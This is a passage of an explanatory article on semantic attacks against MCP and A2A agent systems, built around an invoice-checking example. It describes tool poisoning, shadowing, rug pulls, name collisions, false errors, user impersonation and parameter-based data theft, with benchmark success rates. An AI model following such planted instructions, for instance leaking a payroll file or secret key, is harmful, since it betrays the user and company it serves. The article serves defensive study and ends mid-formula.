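# Semantic and tool-use attacks on multi-agent LLM systems beyond transport security and authentication

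## What are agent protocols, and how does a request travel through them?

An agent protocol is a published set of rules by which AI agents call tools and hand work to one another, often across company boundaries. The two most relevant here are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects an agent to tools and data, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which connects an agent to other agents. Over a network, both rely on standard web encryption and login schemes. A conventional web service returns fields in a fixed format, and a programmer decides in advance what each field can affect. Agent protocols instead carry natural-language instructions, tool outputs and details of delegated work, which a language model interprets while the system runs. *AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026), a formal study of five such protocols, calls this content "semantic payloads".

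Encryption does not make the meaning of such a payload safe. An attacker who cannot read or alter protected messages may still be able to write a well-formed one that leads a model to do what the attacker wants. This is a semantic attack, and where it can start depends on whose words the model reads.

### Agents and their context

An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions in a loop and carries them out by calling tools. The model only produces text. Ordinary software around it supplies the input text and checks whether the output is a final answer or a tool call, which names a function and gives its arguments. For a tool call, the software runs the function, adds the result to the text, and runs the model again.

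A model's context is all the text it reads before it produces its next output. This usually includes the developer's instructions, the user's request, descriptions of the available tools and the results of earlier calls. The software can label these parts, but the model receives them as one sequence, and its training, rather than a hard rule in the software, determines how much weight each part gets.

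In a multi-agent system, several agents work on one task. Often one of them, the orchestrator, splits the task into parts and decides which other agent acts next. A delegation chain forms when an agent passes part of a task to another agent, along with some authority to carry it out, and the recipient does the same in turn.

The examples from here on use one small deployment. An office manager at a furniture maker uses an assistant that her company runs. This assistant is the orchestrator, and it has two MCP servers. The web reader, which an outside vendor operates, fetches web pages and returns their text. The file reader runs on the manager's computer and returns the contents of her documents. For invoices, the assistant can also use A2A to call the invoice checker, a remote agent at another company. Using MCP for tools and A2A for other agents is fairly standard. IBM's *What is A2A protocol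 (Agent2Agent)?* describes a shop whose inventory agent queries stock databases through MCP and whose order agent places orders with suppliers' agents through A2A.

### MCP: from an agent to its tools

Anthropic released MCP in November 2024. Before then, every new data source needed its own custom implementation, according to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*. Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) note in *A2ABREAK*, a security analysis of A2A, that N models and M tools need N × M connectors without a common standard, but N + M with one. Ten models and fifty tools would therefore need 60 connectors instead of 500. Developers adopted MCP quickly, and in July 2026 the Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported close to half a billion downloads a month across its main software kits.

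The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) defines three roles. The host is the application the user interacts with, here the assistant. It creates one client for each server, and each client connects only to that server. The servers provide the capabilities, either as local processes (the file reader) or as remote services (the web reader). By design, a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers. But the host is also responsible for combining context across all its clients, so text from both servers reaches the same model, even though the web reader doesn't receive the manager's files.

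A server can offer three things: tools, which are functions the agent can run; resources, which are data that supply context; and prompts, which are reusable templates. The user picks a prompt, for instance from a menu, and the application decides which resources to load, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Server Features* (2024). The model chooses which tools to use, so most of what follows concerns tools.

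The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specifies the messages exchanged in a tool call. The client first asks the server for its list of tools. The server returns a definition of each one, with a name, a description and a schema (a formal statement of the tool's parameters and their types). In practice, the description is read mainly by the model, which uses it to decide whether and how to call the tool, although the specification labels it "human-readable". After the model picks a tool and fills in the arguments, the client sends the call to the server and passes the result back to the model. Failed calls also add text to the model's input. For example, if a tool rejects a date as badly formatted, the client should show the model the server's error message so that it can correct the date and retry.

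Under the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2025), each MCP client held a continuing session with its server. The revision of 28 July 2026 removed sessions, so each request is now independent. If a server needs to keep data between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket, it returns an identifier as ordinary text, and the model must now copy that identifier into its next call.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) covers only the exchange of context. Each host application decides how to arrange all this text and what to show the model, so two assistants can both follow MCP fully and still give their models quite different input.

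### A2A: from one agent to another

Google introduced A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. Version 1.0 was frozen on 12 March 2026, and on 17 August the project moved into the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP, according to the developer guide *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026). In A2A, a client agent requests work on the user's behalf and a remote agent does it. In the example, the assistant is the client agent and the invoice checker is the remote agent.

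The remote agent publishes an Agent Card, a document that states its identity, skills, address and login requirements. A client normally finds the card at a fixed path on the agent's web domain. The unit of work is a task, which has an identifier, a current state and a history. The parties exchange messages about the task, and whatever the task produces (a report, say) is an artifact. Lotfi and colleagues divide a complete interaction into six stages:

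1. Discovery: the client fetches the Agent Card.
2. Authentication: the client logs in by a method that the card names.
3. Initiation: the client sends its first message, and the remote agent either answers at once or opens a task.
4. Execution: the remote agent works on the task while the client polls for updates or receives them as they come.
5. Interruption: the remote agent may pause to ask for more input or a fresh login, after which execution resumes. This can happen any number of times, or not at all.
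6. Termination: the task ends as completed, failed, canceled or rejected.

Throughout these stages, the client can't see how the remote agent works. Lotfi and colleagues call this opaque execution and treat it as the central design principle of A2A. Agents cooperate using declared skills and exchanged data, without sharing their reasoning, memory or tools. This lets a company sell an agent's services without revealing how it works, but it also means the furniture maker has to take the invoice checker's description of itself largely on trust. The remote agent's operator writes the Agent Card, and signing it is optional.

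Lotfi and colleagues contrast these opaque peers with MCP servers, which they describe as subordinate tool providers under full host control. That description seems to overstate the host's control over a remote server. The assistant's host decides whether to call the web reader and what to send it, but it doesn't control the text that comes back. In that respect, a third-party tool is much like a third-party agent.

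The literature also describes three other protocols. ANP, usually expanded as Agent Network Protocol, exists as a white paper. Zheng and Zhang, who expand it as "Agent Negotiation Protocol", judge its specification the least mature of the five they studied. The Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) was IBM's standard for messages between agents and merged into A2A in August 2025, according to Ghumare. The Agent Client Protocol, which has the same initials, links code editors to coding agents and lets those agents read and write files directly.

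### The security vocabulary

Transport Layer Security (TLS) encrypts connections to web addresses that begin with "https". It keeps messages secret and intact between two directly connected endpoints, and normally lets the client confirm that it has reached the intended server. With mutual TLS, the server also checks the client's certificate, so each side can identify the machine or organisation at the other end.

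An OAuth access token is a credential that lets a program make certain requests, often on a user's behalf and for a limited time, without holding the user's password. A digital signature is a value computed from a document using a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the secret key produced the signature and that the document hasn't changed since. All four mechanisms deal with channels, identities, permissions and data integrity, and none of them checks whether it is wise to act on a message.

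Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model follows as an instruction. Tool poisoning is prompt injection placed in a tool's name, description or parameter definitions. The name "prompt injection" echoes older attacks such as SQL injection, in which a database executes input that it should have stored as data. Zheng and Zhang note that prompt injection differs because a language model interprets the input, and its behaviour is probabilistic. The same injected text may work on one run and fail on the next, so researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of test runs in which the attacker achieved the stated goal.

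A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority to do what they lack the authority to do themselves. The assistant could easily become one, because it has permission to open the manager's files and also reads text written by her timber supplier, who doesn't have that permission. If wording in an invoice led the assistant to open the payroll file and send it elsewhere, every access would use permissions that the assistant really has.

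### One honest request, step by step

Suppose there is no attack, and the manager wants to know whether to pay an invoice for 40 oak panels. Each numbered item below marks a point where outside text enters a model's context. Outside text is text that neither the user nor the company running that model wrote. A real host might skip some of these points or change their order.

1. *Tool definitions, into the assistant's context.* Before the manager types anything, the assistant's two clients ask their servers for lists of tools, and the host places the definitions in the context. The web reader's vendor wrote one set and the developer of the file reader wrote the other. The manager has probably read neither. She now types her request: check the timber supplier's latest invoice against its current prices, and tell me whether to pay.

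2. *The invoice, into the assistant's context.* The model calls the file reader. The host may first ask the manager to approve the call, since the MCP specification recommends that a person should always be able to refuse one. The file reader is local and does exactly what its description promises, but the supplier wrote the document that it returns, which gives a price of €62 a panel.

3. *The price list, into the assistant's context.* The model calls the web reader with the address of the supplier's price page. Back comes the text of the page, including anything that other people were able to post there. The listed price is €58.

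4. *The Agent Card, into the assistant's context.* The assistant looks for an agent that can verify invoices and fetches the invoice checker's card. Ghumare notes that a routing agent reads the card's list of skills when it decides where to send work, and he compares the examples in that list to product copy. (If a developer had fixed the choice of agent in advance, the card's prose might never reach the model.)

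5. *The delegated task, into the invoice checker's context.* The assistant logs in with an access token and sends a message that contains the invoice, the listed prices and a question. To the invoice checker's model all of this is outside text. Some of it is the assistant's wording and some is the supplier's, copied across, so the supplier's words have now reached a model at a company with which the supplier may have no dealings at all.

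6. *Tool results, into the invoice checker's context.* The invoice checker looks up the supplier's tax number in a public register, using a tool of its own. The register's reply enters its context. Because execution is opaque, the assistant learns neither that the lookup took place nor what came back.

7. *A question, into the assistant's context.* The invoice checker pauses the task and asks for the purchase order. The assistant's model reads the question, fetches the order through the file reader and sends it on. The furniture maker wrote that document itself, so it counts as outside text only once it arrives at the invoice checker.

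8. *The report, into the assistant's context.* The task ends as completed, with an artifact that confirms the quantity and the tax number and flags the price. The assistant's model reads the report and tells the manager that the supplier has charged €4 too much on each of 40 panels, and that she should query €160 before she pays.

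## What do encryption and authentication guarantee, and where do they stop?

A message can be false or unwise to act on even when encryption and authentication both work. In the invoice check, the assistant's connections to the web reader and the invoice checker can both be encrypted and authenticated, and the manager can still pay the €160 she should have queried. How that could happen depends on what each mechanism proves and over which part of the route.

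### What each mechanism proves

When the assistant connects to the web reader over TLS, it can confirm that the machine at the other end holds the private key for the web reader's domain, and that nobody on the network between them can read the traffic or change it unnoticed. AI Era's *A2A Protocol*, an unofficial summary of A2A's version 1.0, lists HTTPS as mandatory for production deployments. But clients only "should" check the server's certificate, and a client that skips this check encrypts its messages without knowing who receives them.

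TLS doesn't prove that the web reader passed on the page unchanged. The supplier's site sends its price list to the web reader over one connection, and the web reader sends text to the assistant over another. In between, the text is unencrypted in the vendor's software, which could change €58 to €62. The invoice would then appear to match the price list, and the manager would overpay.

With mutual TLS, one of the login methods that A2A allows, the invoice checker can also confirm that a request comes from the furniture maker's systems. But the company's certificate identifies its software or machine, so it doesn't prove that the manager asked for anything. The connection looks the same whether the manager typed the request, a colleague did, or text in a supplier's document prompted it. Each additional agent in a delegation chain makes the original request harder to trace.

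An OAuth access token can specify its audience, the server at which it is valid. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires an MCP client to name the target server when it requests a token, and requires the server to check that the token was meant for it. den.dev's *Update To MCP Authorization Spec* explains the threat with a customer who searches for a travel-planning server and lands on a page that only seems legitimate. If the customer's token had no audience, a rogue server could collect it and use it at the real service. Specifying the audience lets the real service reject the token because it was issued for the rogue server.

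MCP also forbids token passthrough, in which a server forwards its client's token to another service. The server must instead obtain a separate token to call that service. These protections depend on the authorization server, the login service that issues tokens, and according to the specification, some authorization servers don't support audience binding.

A valid token with a specified audience proves that the authorization server issued it for use at the receiving server with certain permissions, but not that the user wanted the request that comes with it. The assistant's token for the invoice checker is equally valid whether the assistant sends the invoice or, after reading a malicious invoice, sends the payroll file.

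Sometimes the user hasn't consented to the program that holds the token. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes how this can happen when an MCP server acts as a proxy for another company's service and uses one fixed identity there for all its clients. After the user first approves the proxy, the other company's login service may store a cookie in her browser and skip the consent screen next time. An attacker can register a program with the proxy, get the user to click a link, and receive access because of her earlier approval, even though the login service has correctly recognised both the user and the proxy. To prevent this, the proxy must get the user's consent for each client program before it sends her to the login service.

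A signature on an Agent Card covers the card's contents, so it still works after the connection closes. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that the publisher first puts the card into a canonical form, with fixed rules for field order and spacing, so that identical contents always give identical bytes, and then signs those bytes. A client rebuilds the canonical form, fetches the matching public key and checks the signature. According to *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for the agent-building framework AG2, the card tells a client which address to call and how to log in, so someone who substitutes a false card can send the client's calls to another host or remove a login requirement. AG2 leaves both signing and verification off by default, and signing a card gives no protection unless the client checks the signature.

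A mathematically valid signature doesn't establish whose key produced it. A forger could sign a false card with their own key and tell the client where to find the matching public key. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a vendor's guide, points out that the operator therefore needs a policy on which signers to accept, how to obtain their keys and what to do when a key is revoked. With a sound policy, the assistant can verify that the company behind the invoice checker published this card and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the card is accurate. The card might describe an agent that looks up every tax number, and the signature would be just as valid if the agent approved every invoice unread.

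### Missing authentication, broken chains and authenticated harm

An agent may act on something it shouldn't in three situations that are easy to confuse but need different remedies. The simplest is missing authentication. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification *Authorization* (2026) still makes authorization optional, so a server can follow it and accept requests from anyone who can reach the server. Scans have found thousands of MCP services on the public internet, although some of them may require a login. Operators can add a login to servers that lack one.

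In other cases authentication works on every connection, but each check covers only one hop. In the altered price list example, the assistant passes the false price to the invoice checker over another authenticated connection. The checker can verify that the assistant sent €62, but not that the supplier's website ever listed that price.

Zhang (2026), in *Security Analysis of Multi-agents Secured Communication and Limitations of Existing Protocols*, argues that this weakness affects agent systems in general. The document is an individual draft submitted in January 2026 to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols. It expired on 20 July 2026 and is not a standard. Zhang's main point is that TLS protects a message only between adjacent endpoints, so any intermediary that decrypts the message can change its contents without the next recipient noticing.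 HTTP has the same limit. A2A gives messages a structure but doesn't require senders to sign the contents or encrypt them end to end.

The orchestrator is the most exposed intermediary. It usually decrypts everything that passes through it, so whoever compromises it can read, alter, withhold or replay messages between all the other agents. Zhang contrasts this with two other designs. In a fixed workflow, each agent talks only to its neighbours, and the main danger is that the task's context gets corrupted along the way. In a loose network of peers, it is often unclear whom an agent represents. The draft contains no experiments, but its claim about adjacent endpoints follows from where TLS connections begin and end.

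Zhang proposes mandatory signatures on message contents and context, so that a recipient several hops away can check them. If the supplier signed the price list, the web reader couldn't change a price without invalidating the signature. This would work well for text that agents forward word for word, but much less well when they summarise, as they often do. A signature on the original page doesn't cover the assistant's paraphrase, so the invoice checker would need the page to verify anything.

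Messages can still be harmful when authentication works from end to end. Suppose that the supplier is the attacker and signs the invoice after adding wording that leads the assistant to open the payroll file. The signature correctly identifies the sender, and more encryption wouldn't help because the assistant has received exactly what the supplier meant to send. Zhang lists instruction injection among the dangers of unprotected context, but signing context only stops an intermediary from inserting instructions, not the original sender from writing them.

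Zhang discusses one harm that an authenticated sender can cause. None of the protocols in the draft distinguishes a trivial database lookup from a request that triggers a long chain of model reasoning, so an authenticated agent could exhaust another agent's computing budget with requests that look ordinary.

### How MCP's authorization rules changed

Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) counts the revision of 28 July 2026 as the fifth release of the MCP specification. The original release of November 2024 had no comprehensive authorization framework. The Model Context Protocol (2025) project added one, based on OAuth 2.1, on 26 March 2025.

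That framework covered servers that clients reach over HTTP. Those servers "should" conform to it if they support authorization; in internet standards, "should", unlike "must", permits exceptions for good reasons. Under the Model Context Protocol (2025) rules of the same date, local servers that exchange text directly with the host program should instead take their credentials from their environment. The file reader on the manager's computer therefore wouldn't use MCP's OAuth procedure.

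The Model Context Protocol (2025) revision of 18 June 2025 separated the server that accepts tokens from the one that issues them. It made an MCP server an OAuth "resource server", whose metadata now pointed clients to the corresponding authorization server. It also required clients to name the server a token was intended for, which is the source of the audience rule described above.

According to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025), the revision of 25 November 2025 added incremental consent, which lets a server ask for an extra permission when a request needs it, so the client doesn't have to collect every permission at the start. The revision also recommended Client ID Metadata Documents, which let a client program identify itself by a web address where its description is available.

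The July 2026 revision addressed the OAuth mix-up attack, in which an attacker who controls one of an MCP client's authorization servers tries to make the client hand over a login code issued by an honest one. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), authorization servers should now identify themselves in their responses. When a server does so, then before redeeming the code the client must compare that identity with the one it recorded, but no check is required if the server omits its identity. Clients must also keep separate credentials for each authorization server. Dynamic registration, which lets a client register itself automatically, remains available for older systems but is being phased out in favour of the metadata documents.

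The Agentic AI Foundation describes these changes as refinements that introduce no fundamentally new authorization concepts, since OAuth deployments had recognised all of them for years. They make it harder for the wrong program to obtain or reuse a credential, but they don't address the meaning of a request from the right program. In a related change, the Model Context Protocol now puts the tool's name in a header, so that a gateway between client and server can authorize a call without opening the message. A company could use this to block the web reader's tool, but the header wouldn't show whether the manager or an injected instruction had caused a particular call.

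### State handles after the removal of sessions

Before the same revision removed sessions, a server could issue a session identifier, which the client's software sent back in a header with each request. The model didn't need to see it. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), the proposal behind the change, argued that sessions had never had a consistent meaning. ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, while most desktop applications kept one until the user quit. The developer of a shopping server therefore couldn't know whether a basket attached to a session would last for one call or all day. In an automated survey of 1,000 randomly chosen open-source MCP servers, 90% didn't refer to the session identifier in their application code, and only 2.5% used it to store application data.

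The model now has to copy an identifier, called a state handle, between calls. A server can't use the network connection instead, because the Model Context Protocol forbids it to treat an open connection as evidence that two requests belong to the same conversation.

Handles let agents share some resources and keep others separate. Alexander describes an orchestrator that sends several agents to research purchases. The agents should share one shopping basket, but each needs its own browser. A single session can't provide both, but separate handles for the basket and the browsers can.

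The price of this flexibility is that a handle is ordinary text in the model's context. It may turn up in a chat log, in a message to another agent, or in a web address that the assistant opens because an injected instruction led it to. Suppose that the web reader lets its users save pages in folders, and that the assistant has a handle for the manager's folder of quotes from competing timber suppliers. MCP's security guidance describes an attack that would go as follows:

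1. The web reader creates the folder for the manager and returns its handle to the assistant.
2. The timber supplier, who also has an account with the web reader, obtains the handle.
3. The supplier logs in under its own name and asks for the folder with that handle.
4. The web reader confirms that the supplier's login is valid, but doesn't check who owns the folder, and hands over the competitors' quotes.

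Authentication has worked here, since the web reader correctly identifies the requester, but the web reader also treats knowledge of the handle as permission to see the folder. Under MCP's guidance, servers must not accept possession of a handle as authentication, and should store each user's data under both the handle and a user ID taken from the verified token. With this check, the web reader at step 4 would look for a folder with that name belonging to the supplier, find none and refuse the request. Unpredictable handles that expire also help, though mainly against guessing.

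Kale (2026), a practitioner who builds agent systems on MCP, goes further in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, writing that a handle read or planted through prompt injection "is a valid credential". Under the specification and its guidance, that is true only of a server that omits the ownership check or has no login. A server that performs the check would refuse both a stolen handle and an attacker's own handle that injected text had planted in the manager's conversation. The disagreement is more about the headline than the remedy, since Kale recommends validating handles on every request.

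The underlying flaw isn't new either. Alexander notes that the session manager in MCP's own Python kit looked up sessions by identifier alone. It didn't check that the logged-in user had created the session, so any other logged-in user with a leaked identifier could take it over. The identifier now leaks more easily. Backslash Security, a vendor, points out that session identifiers used to stay out of the conversation, beyond the reach of injected text. Akamai, another vendor, credits the revision with ending session hijacking at the protocol level, but warns that developers now have to build the security boundaries themselves.

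The protocol's software can't do that work for them. A handle looks like any other string in a message, and Alexander's advice on how to treat it is explicitly non-binding. A standard MCP client can't detect which strings are handles, or whether the server checks who owns them.

On a server without logins, there is no owner to check, so the handle is the only proof available. Alexander recommends giving such handles at least 128 bits of randomness and a limited lifetime, as for a password-reset link. That makes them impractical to guess, but anyone who reads a handle can use it until it expires. Even the ownership check doesn't protect against misuse by the assistant. If an injected instruction led the assistant to delete the manager's folder, the web reader would receive the right handle from the right user, and the request would pass the check.

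### What the protocols leave unspecified

In March 2026, Zheng and Zhang compared how completely four agent protocols specify their own security. They divided a protocol into six layers, from transport security at the bottom to audit at the top, and judged what each specification provides at each layer. In the table below, "vague" replaces their term "underconstrained", which they use where a specification leaves too much open.

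| Layer | MCP | A2A | ANP | ACP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Transport security | Complete | Complete | Complete | Complete |
| 2. Message transport and format | Gap | Complete | Vague | Complete |
| 3. Sessions and recovery | Gap | Gap | Vague | Gap |
| 4. Identity, capabilities and trust | Gap | Gap | Vague | Gap |
| 5. Meaning of operations and user consent | Gap | Gap | Vague | Gap |
| 6. Audit and accountability | Gap | Gap | Vague | Gap |

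Only transport security is complete in all four protocols, and it comes from the web's existing encryption. At the identity layer, Zheng and Zhang found no protocol that cryptographically ties a list of capabilities to the agent declaring it. A2A's card signatures can do this, but they are optional. At the audit layer, no protocol requires a comprehensive record of what agents did, so a company that discovers a leaked payroll file may be unable to tell which message led to the leak.

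The table covers only what each protocol specifies, and a real deployment may be better or worse than its protocol requires. Zheng and Zhang also chose the criteria, so a "gap" means that a protocol doesn't specify something they think it should. A protocol's designers could reasonably answer that audit belongs in the application. The table's entry for MCP sessions is now out of date. Zheng and Zhang criticised MCP for creating sessions implicitly, with no rules for closing or suspending them, but the July revision removed sessions. Each server's developer now has to decide how long stored data should last, by setting the lifetime of a handle.

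The fifth layer covers the case of the supplier's signed invoice, where every identity is correct but the text can lead the model to do something harmful. According to Zheng and Zhang, one of the protocols treats the user's consent as advisory. Another lets a tool's output change the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) without any integrity check.

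## How can a tool's description or output take control of an agent?

Suppose the vendor of the web reader turns dishonest. It already has an encrypted and authenticated connection to the assistant, and MCP gives it several ways to send text to the assistant's model. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, name three: a tool's description, which the model reads while it plans; the descriptions of the tool's parameters, which it reads while it fills in arguments; and the result of a call. They inspected the code of eleven agent frameworks, the software libraries developers use to build agents, and found that all eleven pass tool descriptions to the model without checking them.

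None of this text has to break MCP's rules, because a description is a string and MCP limits neither its length nor its content. A client that checks only fields and types will therefore accept any wording. What the vendor can achieve depends on which step of a tool call the assistant has reached.

### Listing: instructions in a tool's description

In tool poisoning, the attacker usually words the instruction as a routine step. The attacker might write in the web reader's description that the assistant must open a certain file before fetching a page. Legitimate descriptions also include instructions about what to do first and which other tools to use, so the model cannot reliably distinguish documentation from an attacker's commands. The security company Invariant Labs disclosed the technique on 6 April 2025, according to *MCPXKIT* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of 31 attacks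 on MCP.

A poisoned tool can affect an agent without running, because all tool definitions share one context. The web reader's description can therefore change how the assistant uses the file reader, which Guo and colleagues call shadowing. Suppose the description leads the model to open the payroll file whenever the user asks for a document. The manager's request for an invoice would then produce two calls to the file reader, both with valid arguments and from its usual client, and the vendor would never have to contact the file reader. The payroll data would now be in the assistant's context, and a later call to the web reader could send it outside the company. Guo and colleagues also found that agents could read and change files without the user's confirmation but typically needed approval to run code, which made attacks on files more likely to succeed.

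*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, August 2025) was the first large benchmark of tool poisoning. Its 1,348 test cases, written with help from language models, were based on 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers. Each case paired a harmless user request with a poisoned tool, whose description was written to make the agent misuse a legitimate tool on the same server. Across 20 model settings, the attacks succeeded in 36.5% of valid runs on average. The highest rate was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini.

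The most effective attacks changed one argument in a tool call the user wanted, such as the recipient of an email. They succeeded 46.7% of the time, compared with 26.7% for attacks that added an unrelated action to an ordinary request. Wang and colleagues suggest that a changed argument is harder to notice because the agent still calls the right tool.

Models very rarely recognised the attacks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, in fewer than 3% of cases. When an attack failed, the model had usually ignored the poisoned text. In 18.9% of failures, it tried to call the poisoned tool directly, which didn't count as a successful attack. MCPTox recorded the calls that models produced but didn't execute them, so its rates measure what a model would attempt, not the damage that would follow.

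In a side experiment, Wang and colleagues took injected instructions that other researchers had written for tool results and moved them into tool descriptions. On the model Qwen3-8b, these instructions succeeded only 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for attacks written for descriptions. Their explanation, which they didn't test separately, is that a tool result is the latest thing the model has read, whereas a description sits among many others and has to make clear when its instruction applies. The gap is large enough that a benchmark of attacks through one channel can't be used to judge a model's resistance to attacks through the other.

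### Definitions and code that change after approval

The furniture maker may well have reviewed the web reader before installing it. In a rug pull, the attacker offers a harmless tool, waits for users to approve it, and then changes its definition. The next time the client requests the list of tools, it receives the new definition in a valid reply from the same server under the same identity.

None of the frameworks that Shaikh and Montaruli studied compared a new definition with the old one. They sent five reports of this and related problems to four organisations, which rejected all five. The maintainers of MCP's software kit replied that protection against rug pulls comes from the host's review of tool calls, "not a notification the attacker controls". A malicious server indeed wouldn't announce its own change, but a person who reviews a call to the file reader can't easily judge it without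 knowing that a different tool's description changed overnight. Microsoft replied that an attacker of its AutoGen framework must already control the server, and that its documentation tells developers to treat MCP servers as trusted. That position is consistent for a company that vets its servers and can make sure they still match what it vetted, but a rug pull works because the company can't make sure of that.

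Comparing definitions wouldn't be enough either. In *Beyond Prompt Injection*, Kan, Luo and colleagues (2026) changed only a tool's code, leaving its name, description and parameters unchanged. After such an update, the file reader could return the right invoice and also copy the payroll file to an outsider, with nothing unusual appearing in the model's input. Seven agent frameworks, including Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, applied the permissions granted to the old code to the new code. The attack succeeded 97.6% of the time, while the agent still completed 95.9% of the users' tasks. Some frameworks ask the user to confirm each call, but that confirmation doesn't cover the code the call runs.

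The 97.6% is less surprising given that the experiment assumed the attacker controlled the tool's release channel. After the update, the malicious code runs whenever the agent calls the tool, so the attacker doesn't need to persuade the model. This is a software supply-chain attack rather than a semantic one, but it does show that an unchanged description is no evidence of unchanged behaviour.

### Selection and arguments: winning the call and asking for too much

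If several tools could do a job, the model chooses between them by their names and descriptions, so an attacker can write these to get a malicious tool chosen. Suppose the furniture maker adds a third server, from an unknown developer, with a tool that fetches web pages just as the web reader does. In a name collision, the new tool has the same name as the old one or a very similar one, perhaps with a version number at the end. In preference manipulation, its description contains advertising, such as a claim to be the best tool available. Guo and colleagues mention a malicious email tool whose description states that the original no longer works. These names and descriptions contain no harmful instructions, and honest vendors also praise their products and release new versions, so a filter that looks for suspicious commands has little to detect.

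Frameworks differ in how they handle two tools with the same name. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, Pydantic AI refused to register the duplicate, which stopped 14 of their 45 attack scenarios before the model had read anything. Five other frameworks failed or dropped one of the definitions, so the researchers merged the two tool lists themselves and kept the malicious version, which favoured the attacker.

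When an agent calls an attacker's tool, the attacker receives the arguments, and the tool's schema determines what they include. For example, a tool that fetches web pages needs only an address, but if its schema also has parameters for the user's name and the purpose of the task, the model will often fill them in from its context. This can happen without any injected instruction. The call matches the published schema, so it passes validation, and encryption doesn't keep the data from the attacker, who is the call's recipient.

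### Results: false errors and new instructions

The server also controls what a call returns. In a false error, it reports that the call failed and that the agent must take some other step before it can work. This exploits the model's habit of correcting a failed call and trying again. For instance, the web reader could report that it can't return the price list until it receives the manager's recent purchase orders. The server can also disguise a result as a message from the user with a new, more urgent task. Or it can report that the tool has moved and refer the agent to another one, which carries out the real attack.

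An attack can come through a server that isn't malicious. If the timber supplier plants an instruction in its own price page, a web reader that works correctly will return the page word for word, including the instruction, to the assistant's model. Vetting the server's vendor doesn't prevent this, because the attacker doesn't need an MCP server, only the ability to write something that a tool will fetch. If the assistant then copies the text into its message to the invoice checker, the instruction reaches a second model too.

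### Getting chosen and being obeyed

A malicious tool can use its results against an agent only if the agent calls it. *A2M* (Li, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) treats getting the tool called and steering the agent as separate problems. The first, called attraction, depends on the tool's name and description. The second, called manipulation, depends on what the tool returns. The chance of a successful attack is roughly the chance that the agent calls the tool multiplied by the chance that the result then steers the agent.

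Li and colleagues built malicious tools and tested them against one model, GLM-4.6, on everyday tasks such as travel and office work. On average, the agent called the malicious tool in 93.6% of runs. Three of the attacks aimed to leak a secret key, change the host's configuration, or make the user's task fail. They succeeded in 74.4% of runs, as judged by a second language model from the transcripts. A fourth attack aimed to waste computing and raised the amount a task used to 32.4 times its normal level.

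An attack can get an agent to call a tool but fail to make it leak data, so it is useful to distinguish the two. Li and colleagues paired an older method, which optimises only tool names and descriptions, with fixed tool results that were not adapted to the model. GLM-4.6 called those tools in about 73% of runs but leaked the key in only 4.9%.

Li and colleagues then tried their own tools, unchanged, on four other models. These models called the tools in 63.6% of runs, but the three attacks succeeded in only 24.5%. The gap was widest for GPT-5, which called the malicious tools in 65% to 76% of runs but never leaked the key or changed the configuration. The attack on the user's task did succeed against it in 22.0% of runs. Attractive descriptions seem to work on many models, while manipulative outputs seem to need tailoring to the model that reads them. GPT-5 may also just be harder to manipulate.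 The experiment can't separate these explanations, because they didn't build any tools specifically to attack GPT-5.

Agents may call the malicious tool less often in real deployments than they did in the tests, because the test agent was given the tools relevant to its task directly and Li and colleagues didn't vary how many other tools competed with the malicious one.

### Success rates with real tools

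*MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared attacks from every step of a tool call under the same conditions. The researchers defined 65 user tasks, collected 304 working tools from 25 MCP servers and altered them to make 405 malicious ones. Combining these with six attack goals, such as stopping a program or changing a file, gave 2,000 test cases. Unlike MCPTox, MSB ran the tools and inspected the agent's workspace to see whether the attacker had reached the goal. The table gives the average success rate across ten models for each of the twelve attack types.

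| Attack | Where the attacker's text or request appears | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in a description | Listing | 20.2% |
| Unneeded parameter | Arguments | 76.5% |
| Impersonating the user | Result | 45.7% |
| False error | Result | 39.2% |
| Instruction in retrieved data | Result | 20.0% |
| Similar name, then false error | Selection and result | 14.6% |
| Advertising, then false error | Selection and result | 30.4% |
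| Advertising, then impersonating the user | Selection and result | 32.4% |
| Advertising, then unneeded parameter | Selection and arguments | 42.5% |
| Referral to another tool, then unneeded parameter | Result and arguments | 53.8% |
| Instruction in a description, with false error | Listing and result | 52.9% |
| Instruction in a description, with impersonation | Listing and result | 56.1% |

The overall average was about 40%. Unneeded parameters scored highest by a wide margin, but Zhang and colleagues' example is a parameter for the language model's name. An agent that fills in such a field might not fill in a password as readily.

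Zhang and colleagues conclude that combined attacks reinforce each other. This is true when a poisoned description and a poisoned result push towards the same goal, as in the last two rows, but not when the agent must first choose the malicious tool over an honest one. Impersonating the user worked 45.7% of the time alone but only 32.4% after advertising, and the success rate for unneeded parameters fell from 76.5% to 42.5%. The two-stage account predicts such a drop, because an agent that chooses the honest tool is never exposed to the second stage of the attack.

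An agent can be safe simply because it does very little, so MSB also reports a combined measure called net resilient performance (NRP):

NRP = PUA × (1 − ASR)

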